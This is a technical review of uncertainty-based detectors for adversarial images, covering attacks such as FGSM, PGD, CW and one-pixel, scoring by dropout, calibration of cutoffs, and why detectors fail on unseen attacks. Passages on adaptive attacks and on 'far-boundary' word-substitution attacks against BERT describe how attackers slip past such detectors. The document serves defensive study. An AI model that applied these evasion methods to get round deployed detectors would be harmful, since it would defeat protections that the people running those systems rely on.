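# Uncertainty thresholds for detecting adversarial images: calibration on attack samples and failure on unseen attacks

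## Adversarial images, uncertainty scores and the flagging rule

An adversarial image is one that someone has slightly altered to make an image classifier get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Some researchers train classifiers to resist such images, while others try to detect them. One kind of detector computes an uncertainty score for each incoming image, which is higher when the classifier is less confident in its prediction, and flags the image when the score exceeds a cutoff.

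How well the detector works depends heavily on its cutoff score. In one method, the defender attacks some images in advance and sets the cutoff a chosen number of standard deviations below their mean uncertainty score. Another method sets it using only ordinary images. Judging either method requires knowing how attacks work, how a network's uncertainty is turned into a number, and how to measure the detector's successes and mistakes.

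### Perturbation budgets

A clean image is one that nobody has altered to fool the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) use "clean" this way in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, but they call every image an attack produces "adversarial", and they warn that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label. Anyone comparing published detection figures should therefore check whether each figure includes failed attacks.

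An attacker with no limits could swap one photograph for another, so researchers set a perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, that caps the size of the change. The L-infinity measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Digital images store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and change every other value in the image by up to 8 steps at the same time. The L2 measure is the straight-line length of the whole change, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change all of them by about 2.3 steps each, or a single one by 127. A third measure, L0, is the number of altered pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

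*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant classifiers, limits perturbations to 8/255 (L-infinity) and 0.5 (L2) for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 (L-infinity) for the larger photographs of ImageNet. These limits are meant to keep the true label unchanged. But 8/255 may make detectors look better than they are. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all images attacked at that limit with RobustBench's standard attack suite, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. *USAD* (2026), which tests batches of images instead of single ones, covers a wider range, from 8/255 down to 1/255.

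### Seven attacks

Most attacks start from the gradient of the classifier's loss. The loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change increases it fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes one step in that direction and spends the whole budget on every pixel:

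$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

where $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its true label and $J$ the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the step many times at a small size and clips the result after each one, so that no pixel leaves the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the search begins at a random point inside the budget and returns to the nearest permitted image after every step. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

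*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. It treats the classifier as linear near the image, computes the shortest L2 step to the nearest class boundary, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary, which leaves the image only just past it.

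The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, usually shortened to CW, also keeps the change $\delta$ small, but it solves an explicit optimization problem:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The term $f$ falls as the score of the chosen wrong class rises relative to the other classes, and stops falling once that class leads by a margin $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the wrong answer gets against the size of the change. With $\kappa = 0$, the chosen class only needs to barely lead. A larger $\kappa$ produces wrong answers that the network gives with high confidence, which a detector based on uncertainty may miss.

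Two more attacks alter only a few pixels. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by how strongly changing them would favour a chosen wrong class, alters the highest-ranked ones, and repeats until the label changes or it reaches its pixel limit. The one-pixel attack from *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes a single pixel by any amount. It needs no gradients because it uses an evolutionary search, which generates 400 candidate changes per round and keeps the better ones using only the classifier's output probabilities. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, its success rate against three networks ranged from 22.6% to 35.2%.

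### Why a softmax probability is a poor guide

The obvious choice for an uncertainty score is the classifier's own output. In its last step, the softmax, a classifier turns raw class scores, called logits, into positive numbers that sum to 1. An output of 0.98 does not necessarily mean that the predicted class has a 98% chance of being correct.

The softmax calculates probabilities only from the gaps between logits, so a high probability does not show that the training data support the prediction. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the problem using a point far from all the training data. A trained network is a single curve fitted to that data. Many other curves would have fitted about as well but would disagree far from the data. The softmax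 uses only the one curve, so it can return a probability of 1 even there.

Attacks can make a network assign high softmax probabilities to wrong labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15%, giving the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Training on attacked images reduced the MNIST error rate on such images to 17.9%, but the average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. A rule that flagged only images with low softmax probabilities would have missed many of these images.

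### Three scores from repeated passes

A better approach is to compare the outputs of several plausible networks. Monte Carlo dropout does this with a single trained network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and engineers normally disable it afterward. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on. They run the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units off each time, and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of the model's uncertainty. The network needs no changes, but each image now requires $T$ passes.

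Write $p_{t,c}$ for the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar p_c$ for the average over all passes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare the three scores that detectors use most. Predictive variance, also called softmax variance, is the spread of each class's probability across the $T$ passes, averaged over the $C$ classes:

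$$V = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left(p_{t,c}-\bar p_c\right)^2$$

Predictive entropy measures how evenly the averaged prediction divides among the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equal:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c$$

Mutual information is that total entropy minus the expected entropy, which is the average entropy of the individual passes:

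$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs, and three dropout passes over one image give the following.

| Pass | Cat | Dog | Entropy of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.611 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.536 |

The cat probabilities differ from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the squared differences are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.06. The dog probabilities have the same squared differences, so the variance is $V = 0.06$. The predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 = 0.673$. The expected entropy is the average of the last column, 0.536. Mutual information is the difference, $0.673 - 0.536 = 0.137$.

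Now suppose that all three passes had returned 0.60 and 0.40. The predictive entropy would still be 0.673, but the variance and the mutual information would both be zero, because every pass gave the same near-even split. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the data that further training would not remove. Disagreement between passes suggests epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Smith and Gal argue that a detector should look for epistemic uncertainty. A detector based on entropy would also flag a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, which has high entropy but is not an attack.

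They also explain why the simple variance tends to behave like mutual information. Expanding the logarithms in $I$ as a series gives a leading term equal to the variance summed over the classes. In the example, that sum is 0.12, close to the exact value of $I$, 0.137.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, describe the entropy of the averaged prediction as the most widely accepted measure of total uncertainty, but they also report objections to it, including that it lacks some expected theoretical properties. Critics question how well the parts of the subtraction correspond to noise and ignorance, but they don't dispute the subtraction itself.

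Mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so an image on which the averaged prediction is nearly certain must score low on both. The scores are also random. Smith and Gal used 20 passes per image, and another 20 would have given slightly different scores, so the rule may flag an image near the cutoff on one run but not on the next.

### Scores from a single pass

Twenty passes per image is a lot of computation for a busy system, but some networks produce an uncertainty score in one pass. An evidential network, for example, gives each class an amount of evidence $e_c \geq 0$ instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_c = e_c + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is $\alpha_c / S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the parameters, and a common uncertainty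 score is the number of classes divided by $S$. With two classes, evidence of 2 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and an uncertainty of 2/4 = 0.5. Evidence of 26 and 8 gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 2/36, about 0.06. The score can therefore distinguish predictions based on little evidence from those based on a lot, even when the probabilities are the same, provided that the network has learned to assign little evidence to unfamiliar images.

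Other networks carry a variance through the layers along with the usual values. In *Self-Assessment and Robust Anomaly Detection with Bayesian Deep Learning*, Carannante, Dera and colleagues treat the weights as random variables and pass a mean and a covariance matrix from each layer to the next. In the simplest version, the mean goes through each activation function $\psi$, and the covariance $\Sigma$ becomes $J\Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ holds the slopes of $\psi$ at the mean. For a single unit, this multiplies the variance by the square of the slope, so a variance of 0.5 and a slope of 0.2 give a new variance of 0.02. The uncertainty score is the output variance for the predicted class. The network learns these variances during training, whereas Monte Carlo dropout estimates them afterwards by sampling.

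### The flagging rule and its error rates

Whatever the score, the rule is the same. Let $u(x)$ be the uncertainty score of image $x$ and $\tau$ the cutoff:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } u(x) > \tau$$

The images whose scores the defender uses to choose $\tau$ form the calibration sample. They may be attacked, clean or a mixture.

The alarm's detection rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Published figures do not always follow these definitions. Carannante and colleagues, for instance, measure the share of misclassified images that the alarm flags, whatever caused the mistake, and the share of correctly classified images that it flags. They therefore count a flag on an attacked image as a false alarm if the network still classifies the image correctly.

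Lowering the cutoff can raise either rate but never reduce it. For example, five clean images might have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12, and five attacked images might have scores of 0.04, 0.09, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.20.

| Cutoff | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.035 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.06 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.13 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff. The area under it, called the ROC-AUC or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial image scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. In the example, the adversarial image scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1, and a score unrelated to attacks has an AUC of about 0.5.

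AUC can also fall well below 0.5. Smith and Gal attacked a classifier of cat and dog photographs with BIM and compared the attacked images with a mixture of clean and noisy ones. At the smaller of their two attack budgets, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 and predictive entropy had an AUC of 0.07. Predictive entropy was usually lower for the attacked images than for the others, so a rule that flags high entropy would mostly have flagged the wrong images.

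Even a good AUC doesn't determine the cutoff. All three rows of the table have an AUC of 0.88, and choosing among them means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing an attack. That depends on how common attacks are. If 100 images in 10,000 are adversarial and the rates in the middle row hold, the alarm catches 80 attacks and also flags 1,980 clean images. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores. If a different network produced scores half as large in the same order, its AUC would be identical, but the first network's cutoff of 0.13 would catch no attacks.

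A single cutoff also doesn't work equally well against every attack. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) tests a detector that computes an entropy score as a mask slides across the image. With a cutoff of 0.1, the detector identified more than 75% of the adversarial images from most of the ten attacks tested, but a smaller share of those from BIM and the one-pixel attack.

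### Known, unseen and adaptive attacks

For a given detector, an attack is known if the calibration sample included images made with it at the same settings, and unseen otherwise. The label depends only on the calibration sample, so even a famous attack can be unseen. If a defender calibrates only on PGD at 8/255, DeepFool is unseen and so, strictly, is PGD at 2/255. An attack can be unseen even if the attacker doesn't know that a detector exists.

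*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it, and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker, such as the perturbation budget. To get past an uncertainty alarm, the adversary needs both a wrong label and a score below the cutoff. An existing method such as PGD becomes adaptive once its loss includes a penalty for high uncertainty, and the images it then produces may be very different from the ordinary PGD images on which a defender calibrated the alarm.

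Adaptive tests are also easy to do badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had already attempted adaptive attacks. They conclude that such testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it. Randomized defences are particularly hard to test. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized classifiers from RobustBench because randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, which can cause standard attacks to fail even when the model is no more robust. Monte Carlo dropout introduces the same kind of randomness, so an off-the-shelf attack may fail to get past a dropout-based alarm because its gradients are noisy. An attacker can reduce that noise by averaging over many passes.

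## Why attacked images often make a model less certain

An uncertainty threshold can detect attacks only if attacked images tend to get higher uncertainty scores than clean ones. The definition of an adversarial image doesn't guarantee this, because it requires only that the network assign a wrong label, no matter how certain the network is.

Researchers have two explanations for why uncertainty scores often rise on attacked images. One is that attacks move images away from the training data, into regions where plausible versions of the model disagree. The other is that many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image near a decision boundary, where any classifier is unsure. Both can be true at once, but if only the boundary matters, the uncertainty should disappear when an attack continues after the label has changed.

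### A detector built on the off-data idea

Very few possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs or handwritten digits. Many researchers believe that those few form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all arrangements. Moving along the surface changes what an image shows, for example from a 5 to a 6. An attack changes the network's label without changing what the image shows, so it seems that the attack must push the image off the surface.

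Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this assumption. It computes two numbers for each image. One is the variance across 50 dropout passes. The other is a density estimate, which measures how close the image is to the training images of the class that the network predicts:

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

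Here $X_t$ contains the training images of the predicted class $t$, $\phi(x)$ is the activations of the network's last hidden layer for image $x$, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. An attacked image far from its predicted class gets a low density. Density may miss an attacked image that lands very close to that class, and the dropout variance is meant to catch such cases.

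They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, using FGSM, BIM, JSMA and a version of CW that alters few pixels. The detector had to separate attacked images from a mix of clean images and images with random noise of matching size, so it could not succeed by flagging every altered image. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each of the two numbers, reached an overall AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

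Feinman and colleagues' description of the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm" is true only of the two numbers, which anyone can compute without having seen an attack. They trained the logistic regression on images from the same four attacks that they used to test it, so the AUCs don't measure performance on unseen attacks. According to Smith and Gal, the method was the partial exception in a 2017 survey by Carlini and Wagner in which every other defence failed.

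Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, checked whether the effect was specific to dropout. They trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST, one of them using Monte Carlo dropout. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and the other three kinds approximate that distribution in different ways:

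- Bayes by Backprop gives each weight its own mean and variance.
- Variational matrix Gaussian treats each layer's weights as a whole and allows correlations among them.
- Probabilistic backpropagation passes means and variances forward through the layers.

One study attacked four networks with FGSM, using the gradient of the average prediction over 100 sampled sets of weights. It measured predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of sampled sets of weights that do not predict the most common class. All three increased with the strength of the attack in every network. FGSM images made against a separate, ordinary network also raised these measures.

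Random noise had much the same effect, which Rawat and colleagues took as a sign that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the data. But their evidence is fairly narrow, because they used only one single-step attack on one simple dataset. Their closest comparison between attacks and noise used a budget of 0.5, which is half the brightness range and about 16 times the usual 8/255. The probabilistic backpropagation network was also highly confident about some images of pure noise, even though these look nothing like handwritten digits.

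### Do attacks leave the data?

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the first step of the off-data explanation directly. They generated images of the letters A to J by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images belonged to the surface. For each image attacked with PGD, they searched for the nearest image on the surface. It was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost straight off the surface. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the surface from neighbouring images.

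But an attack can also stay on the surface where the data lie. Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model to turn a short list of numbers into an image, then searched for changes to those numbers that would fool the classifier. The resulting images had meaningful changes, such as an 8 without its tail, whereas ordinary attacks add what looks like random noise. They were also much harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) uses an artificial dataset in which the data lie on spheres, and runs PGD with an extra step that returns each point to its sphere. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher success rates for approximately on-surface attacks than for off-surface ones. So attacks that change pixels freely typically leave the surface, but an attacker can avoid this.

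### Do models disagree away from the data?

The next step in the argument is that models disagree about images far from the training data. Gal and Smith (2018) make the strongest case for this in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*. If a Bayesian network fits its training data perfectly, every plausible set of weights gives the right answer on the training images, but different sets can give different answers on other images.

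Gal and Smith turn this into a proof for a two-class model. A prediction counts as confident if one class has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ for example. (This $\epsilon$ is a probability, not a perturbation budget.) The model's output changes continuously, so around each training image there is a small region in which the prediction remains confident and correct. They assume that, outside all these regions, mutual information exceeds $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction split $\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$, which is 0.325 for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 there, and neither class can have a probability above 0.9. Every image is therefore either near a training image and correctly classified, or given an uncertain prediction. To keep the model from rejecting everything new, they also assume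 that it is built to account for changes that don't affect the label, such as small shifts.

The proof therefore assumes that uncertainty rises fast enough away from the data, which is what a detector needs. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have not proved that such a network exists, but their experiments suggest that a small network can come close. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard for Bayesian networks, on artificial digits whose probability they could calculate. Mutual information was higher for less probable images, and images became less probable as an attack proceeded. A strong iterative attack with a budget of 0.1 changed the labels this network gave to 14% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%.

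Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, dispute the general claim. They studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian calculations can be exact, so a poor approximation could not explain a poor result. With common network designs, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data came from. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) describes a model whose uncertainty is high everywhere except around the training points, but concludes that Bayesian uncertainty does not generally have this property. Gal and Smith also accept that their result depends on the design of the network. A defender therefore has to check each model for disagreement away from the data.

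### Mutual information and the holes in dropout

If attacked images do lie outside the distribution of the data, mutual information should distinguish them from images that are merely ambiguous. Smith and Gal tested this by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produces a double exposure unlike anything in the training data. Blending the digits inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, produces a plausible digit that could belong to either class. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked for the double exposures but stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits, because the training data contained similar images.

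Unlike a double exposure, an attacked image has been changed to raise the probability of a wrong class or lower that of the right one. As a side effect, this tends to concentrate the prediction on a single class, which lowers the entropy and therefore the upper limit on mutual information. So an attack can move an image away from the training data while also lowering the uncertainty score that should reveal it.

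Dropout also fails to flag some meaningless images. Smith and Gal compressed MNIST to two dimensions, converted points across the resulting map back into images, and measured the dropout network's mutual information on each one. It was often high away from the digits, but the map had holes where the network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it labeled a 2. They suggest that dropout explores only small variations on one trained network, while networks trained from other starting points would give different answers. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

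Gal and Smith compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a more accurate method, on the same kind of map. They found holes where mutual information was zero under dropout but not under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They used these holes to design an attack that needs no gradients. It searches the map for points that are far from the training data but have low mutual information under dropout, and converts them into images. The images don't resemble any original, so they aren't adversarial in the usual sense, but they show that dropout can give low mutual information for an image far from the training data.

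Results on real photographs were also uneven. In Smith and Gal's test with cats and dogs, mutual information was useful mainly for detecting iterative attacks. Against a single-step gradient attack, its AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. They had applied dropout only to the retrained layers at the end of the network, so the earlier layers gave the same output on every pass.

### Stopping at the boundary

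The boundary explanation does not depend on any of these assumptions about data. Two leading classes have equal probability at a decision boundary, so an image that has only just crossed it must have high entropy. Dropout variance is usually high there too. Suppose two passes produce logit gaps of −0.8 and 1.2 between two classes. The leading class's probabilities are then 0.31 and 0.77, and the variance is about 0.05. If the attack moves the image further, so that the gaps become 7 and 9, the passes still differ by two logits. But the probabilities are now 0.9991 and 0.9999, and the variance is less than a millionth. The passes would have to differ by much more for the variance to remain noticeable. Gaps of 2 and 14, for instance, give a variance of about 0.004.

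Feinman and colleagues ran BIM on images with two stopping rules, which provides a test of this. BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The table gives the share of attacked images with a higher dropout variance than their originals, and the share with a lower density.

| Attack | Variance rises, MNIST | Variance rises, CIFAR-10 | Density falls, MNIST | Density falls, CIFAR-10 |
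|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 83.4% | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 4.0% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| CW | 98.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 92.4% |

On CIFAR-10, running the same attack for longer cut the share of images with increased dropout variance from 83.4% to 4.0%. Density still fell for almost all of these images, which suggests that they had moved away from the training images of their new class, even though the dropout passes agreed about them. The combined detector still had an AUC of 95.4% on these images, which a rule that flags high dropout variance could not have achieved.

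Gal and Smith's results for the ordinary network show a similar reversal. With a budget of 0.1, when about half of the labels had changed, the network's average entropy on attacked images was 0.45. With a budget of 0.2, when 97% had changed, it was 0.03.

*USAD* treats distance from the data and closeness to the boundary as separate effects and measures each with its own statistic. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, spreading the points out or moving them closer to the boundary, without doing both, changed only the corresponding statistic. On CIFAR-10 images attacked at 1/255, both effects varied with the attack. FGSM images were closest to the boundary and changed the spread of the network's features the most, by 0.140, compared with 0.080 for PGD and 0.070 for CW. FGSM has no rule for stopping at the boundary, but with such a small budget its single step may barely carry an image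 across.

### Text attacks that go further

The most direct study of the boundary explanation concerns text classifiers. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that replace words or characters until the predicted label changes. The detectors they examined mostly caught texts whose two most likely classes had similar probabilities. They therefore created "far-boundary" examples by continuing each search until the wrong label had a probability of at least 90%, or 70% for one dataset. They chose these levels so that the model would be about as confident on attacked texts as on clean ones. In a headline about the Video Game Awards, for example, the usual attack replaced "Video" with "tv" and gave a wrong topic a probability of 57%. The longer search replaced "Game" with "play" and reached 90%.

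Existing detectors did much worse on these examples. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of clean texts, a density-based detector caught 62.9% of ordinary attacked film reviews but only 31.9% of far-boundary ones. A detector based on softmax probability fell from 64.0% to 31.2%. Yin and colleagues call some of these results worse than random guessing because the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell below 50. That standard is harsh, since a detector that flagged 10% of all texts at random would have an F1 score of about 17. In the cases they highlight, the density detector still had an AUC between 72.6% and 85.2%, so attacked texts still tended to score higher than clean ones, but far fewer of them exceeded the cutoff than with ordinary attacks.

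Dropout variance held up better. For attacks on BERT, a language model, its detection rate rose in seven of the sixteen combinations of attack and dataset and fell in nine, never changing by more than 12 percentage points. This favours the off-data explanation, because the dropout passes still disagreed after the attack had moved away from the boundary.

Dropout variance survived in text but collapsed on CIFAR-10, possibly because the text attacks stopped once they reached their target, whereas an image attack with a fixed number of steps can continue to near certainty. Probabilities that average $p$ cannot have a variance above $p(1-p)$. At an average of 0.9 the limit is 0.09, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement, but at 0.999 it is only 0.001. Text attacks also replace whole words or characters and cannot make tiny changes to thousands of values at once, so their detection rates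 don't carry over to images.

In other image experiments, Schweighofer and colleagues found that FGSM raised the attacked network's entropy while PGD lowered it, although disagreement among separately trained networks still helped to detect the PGD images. High uncertainty may therefore result from how some attacks search, and especially from when they stop, rather than from a property shared by all adversarial inputs. A defender who finds high uncertainty in one set of attacked images cannot assume that another attack will produce it.

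## How a cutoff is computed from attacked images

Attacks differ in how much uncertainty they produce, so a cutoff computed from attacked images depends on which attacks the defender uses to make them. The calculation is short, but the defender must first make several choices, each of which can change the cutoff substantially.

### The calibration procedure

The mean-minus-k rule places the cutoff $k$ standard deviations below the mean uncertainty score of the attacked images. A defender applies it as follows.

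1. Choose the attacks and their strengths. In the tests by Rawat and colleagues, stronger FGSM attacks produced higher uncertainty, so a defender who calibrates only on strong FGSM images gets a high cutoff, and weaker ones may stay below it.
2. Attack clean images that are not in the training set and that the network classifies correctly. If the network already gets an image wrong, the attack will seem to have succeeded even if it did nothing.
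3. Keep the attacked images that fool the network, and decide what to do with the rest. Failed attacks can have very different scores from successful ones.
4. Score each image with the network, score and number of dropout passes that the alarm will use. Fewer passes make the scores noisier, which increases their standard deviation.
5. Summarize the scores. The mean-minus-k rule uses the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$, while other methods use only an average or a quantile.
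6. Set the cutoff by choosing $k$. A larger $k$ gives a lower cutoff.
7. Measure the false alarm rate on clean images not used in the earlier steps. If it is too high, reduce $k$ and accept more missed attacks, or find a better score.

For $n$ attacked images $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$, steps 5 and 6 are:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u(x'_i), \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(u(x'_i)-m\right)^2}, \qquad \tau = m - k s$$

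The five attacked images in the earlier example had scores of 0.04, 0.09, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.124 and their standard deviation is 0.055. With $k = 1$, the cutoff is 0.069, and the alarm flags four of the five attacked images and one of the five clean ones. Raising $k$ to 2 lowers the cutoff to 0.015, and the alarm then flags every attacked image but also four of the five clean ones. The formula does not prevent these false alarms because clean scores are not used until step 7.

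Suppose the image with a score of 0.04 was a failed attack, which the network still classified correctly. Excluding it raises the mean to 0.145 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.039, so the cutoff for $k = 2$ rises from 0.015 to 0.067. The new cutoff catches all four successful attacks with one false alarm instead of four. A low-scoring failed attack has a large effect because it lowers the mean and widens the spread.

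Catching failed attacks can still be useful. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes a detector that compares a network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it, and reports separate detection rates for successful and failed attacks. According to the paper, flagging a failed attack can reveal an attacker early, whereas flagging a legitimate image is always a mistake. A defender can likewise calibrate on successful attacks and count failed ones separately.

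Combining several attacks in one sample can also distort the cutoff, because the standard deviation then includes the gap between the attacks' average scores. Suppose scores average 0.30 for attack A and 0.10 for attack B, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. An equal mixture has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.102. With $k = 1$ the cutoff is 0.098, which misses almost half of B's images if their scores are symmetric around the average. With $k = 2$ it is −0.004, so the alarm flags every image. Computing a cutoff for each attack separately and using the lower one gives 0.06 for $k = 2$, which catches nearly all the images from both attacks.

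### Two cutoffs and a second look

Alshemali, Graham and Kalita (2019), in *Toward Robust Image Classification*, use two uncertainty cutoffs instead of one. Their detector runs each MNIST digit through a dropout network several times and averages the logits to get a provisional label. Its uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predictions across those passes. This score differs from the $s$ in the mean-minus-k rule, which measures the spread of scores across many images.

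An image that scores above the high cutoff counts as adversarial, and one that scores below the low cutoff counts as clean. For an image between the two, the detector takes five overlapping crops, from the four corners and the centre, enlarges each to full size and classifies it. If at least four crops get the provisional label, the image counts as clean; otherwise it counts as adversarial.

The crops make a low cutoff practical because many of the extra clean images it flags can still pass the second check. Alshemali and colleagues tested different levels of agreement among the crops and got the best accuracy by requiring four of five to agree.

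The paper's account of how the uncertainty cutoffs were set is much shorter. The researchers adjusted the levels "based on the information gain to improve accuracy", and used the result to calculate the high and low cutoffs. The paper doesn't give the cutoff values, the number of dropout passes or the images that supplied the scores, so another defender could not reproduce the cutoffs. It also gives no multiple of a standard deviation, so it isn't an example of the mean-minus-k rule.

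They tested the detector separately on FGSM, JSMA and BIM, each time on 10,000 images, half clean and half attacked. They removed the clean images that the network misclassified, along with the attacked versions of those images. The paper uses "false negative" for a clean image that the detector flags as adversarial, which reverses the usual meaning. Its counts give the following rates.

| Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy on images passed as clean |
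|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.3% | 5.1% | 99.0% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 5.0% | 99.0% |

The paper also reports that attacked images made up 2.7% of those passed as clean in the FGSM test, which fits the reversed meaning. Under the usual meaning, the FGSM figures would give a detection rate of 94.9% and a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and attacked images would make up 5.0% of those passed as clean.

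These figures include failed attacks. Without the defence, the network classified 59% of the mixed FGSM set correctly. Since it classifies about 98% of clean images correctly, it must also have classified roughly a fifth of the FGSM images correctly. More than 60% of the FGSM images that the detector missed ended up with the correct label, so counting only successful attacks would leave far fewer misses.

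The paper doesn't report results for the uncertainty cutoffs without the crops, or how many images fell between the two cutoffs, so these tests don't show how much of the success came from uncertainty. Alshemali and colleagues also compare their average detection accuracy of 97% with the average AUC of 95.31% that Feinman and colleagues reached on MNIST, but accuracy at one pair of cutoffs isn't comparable with an AUC.

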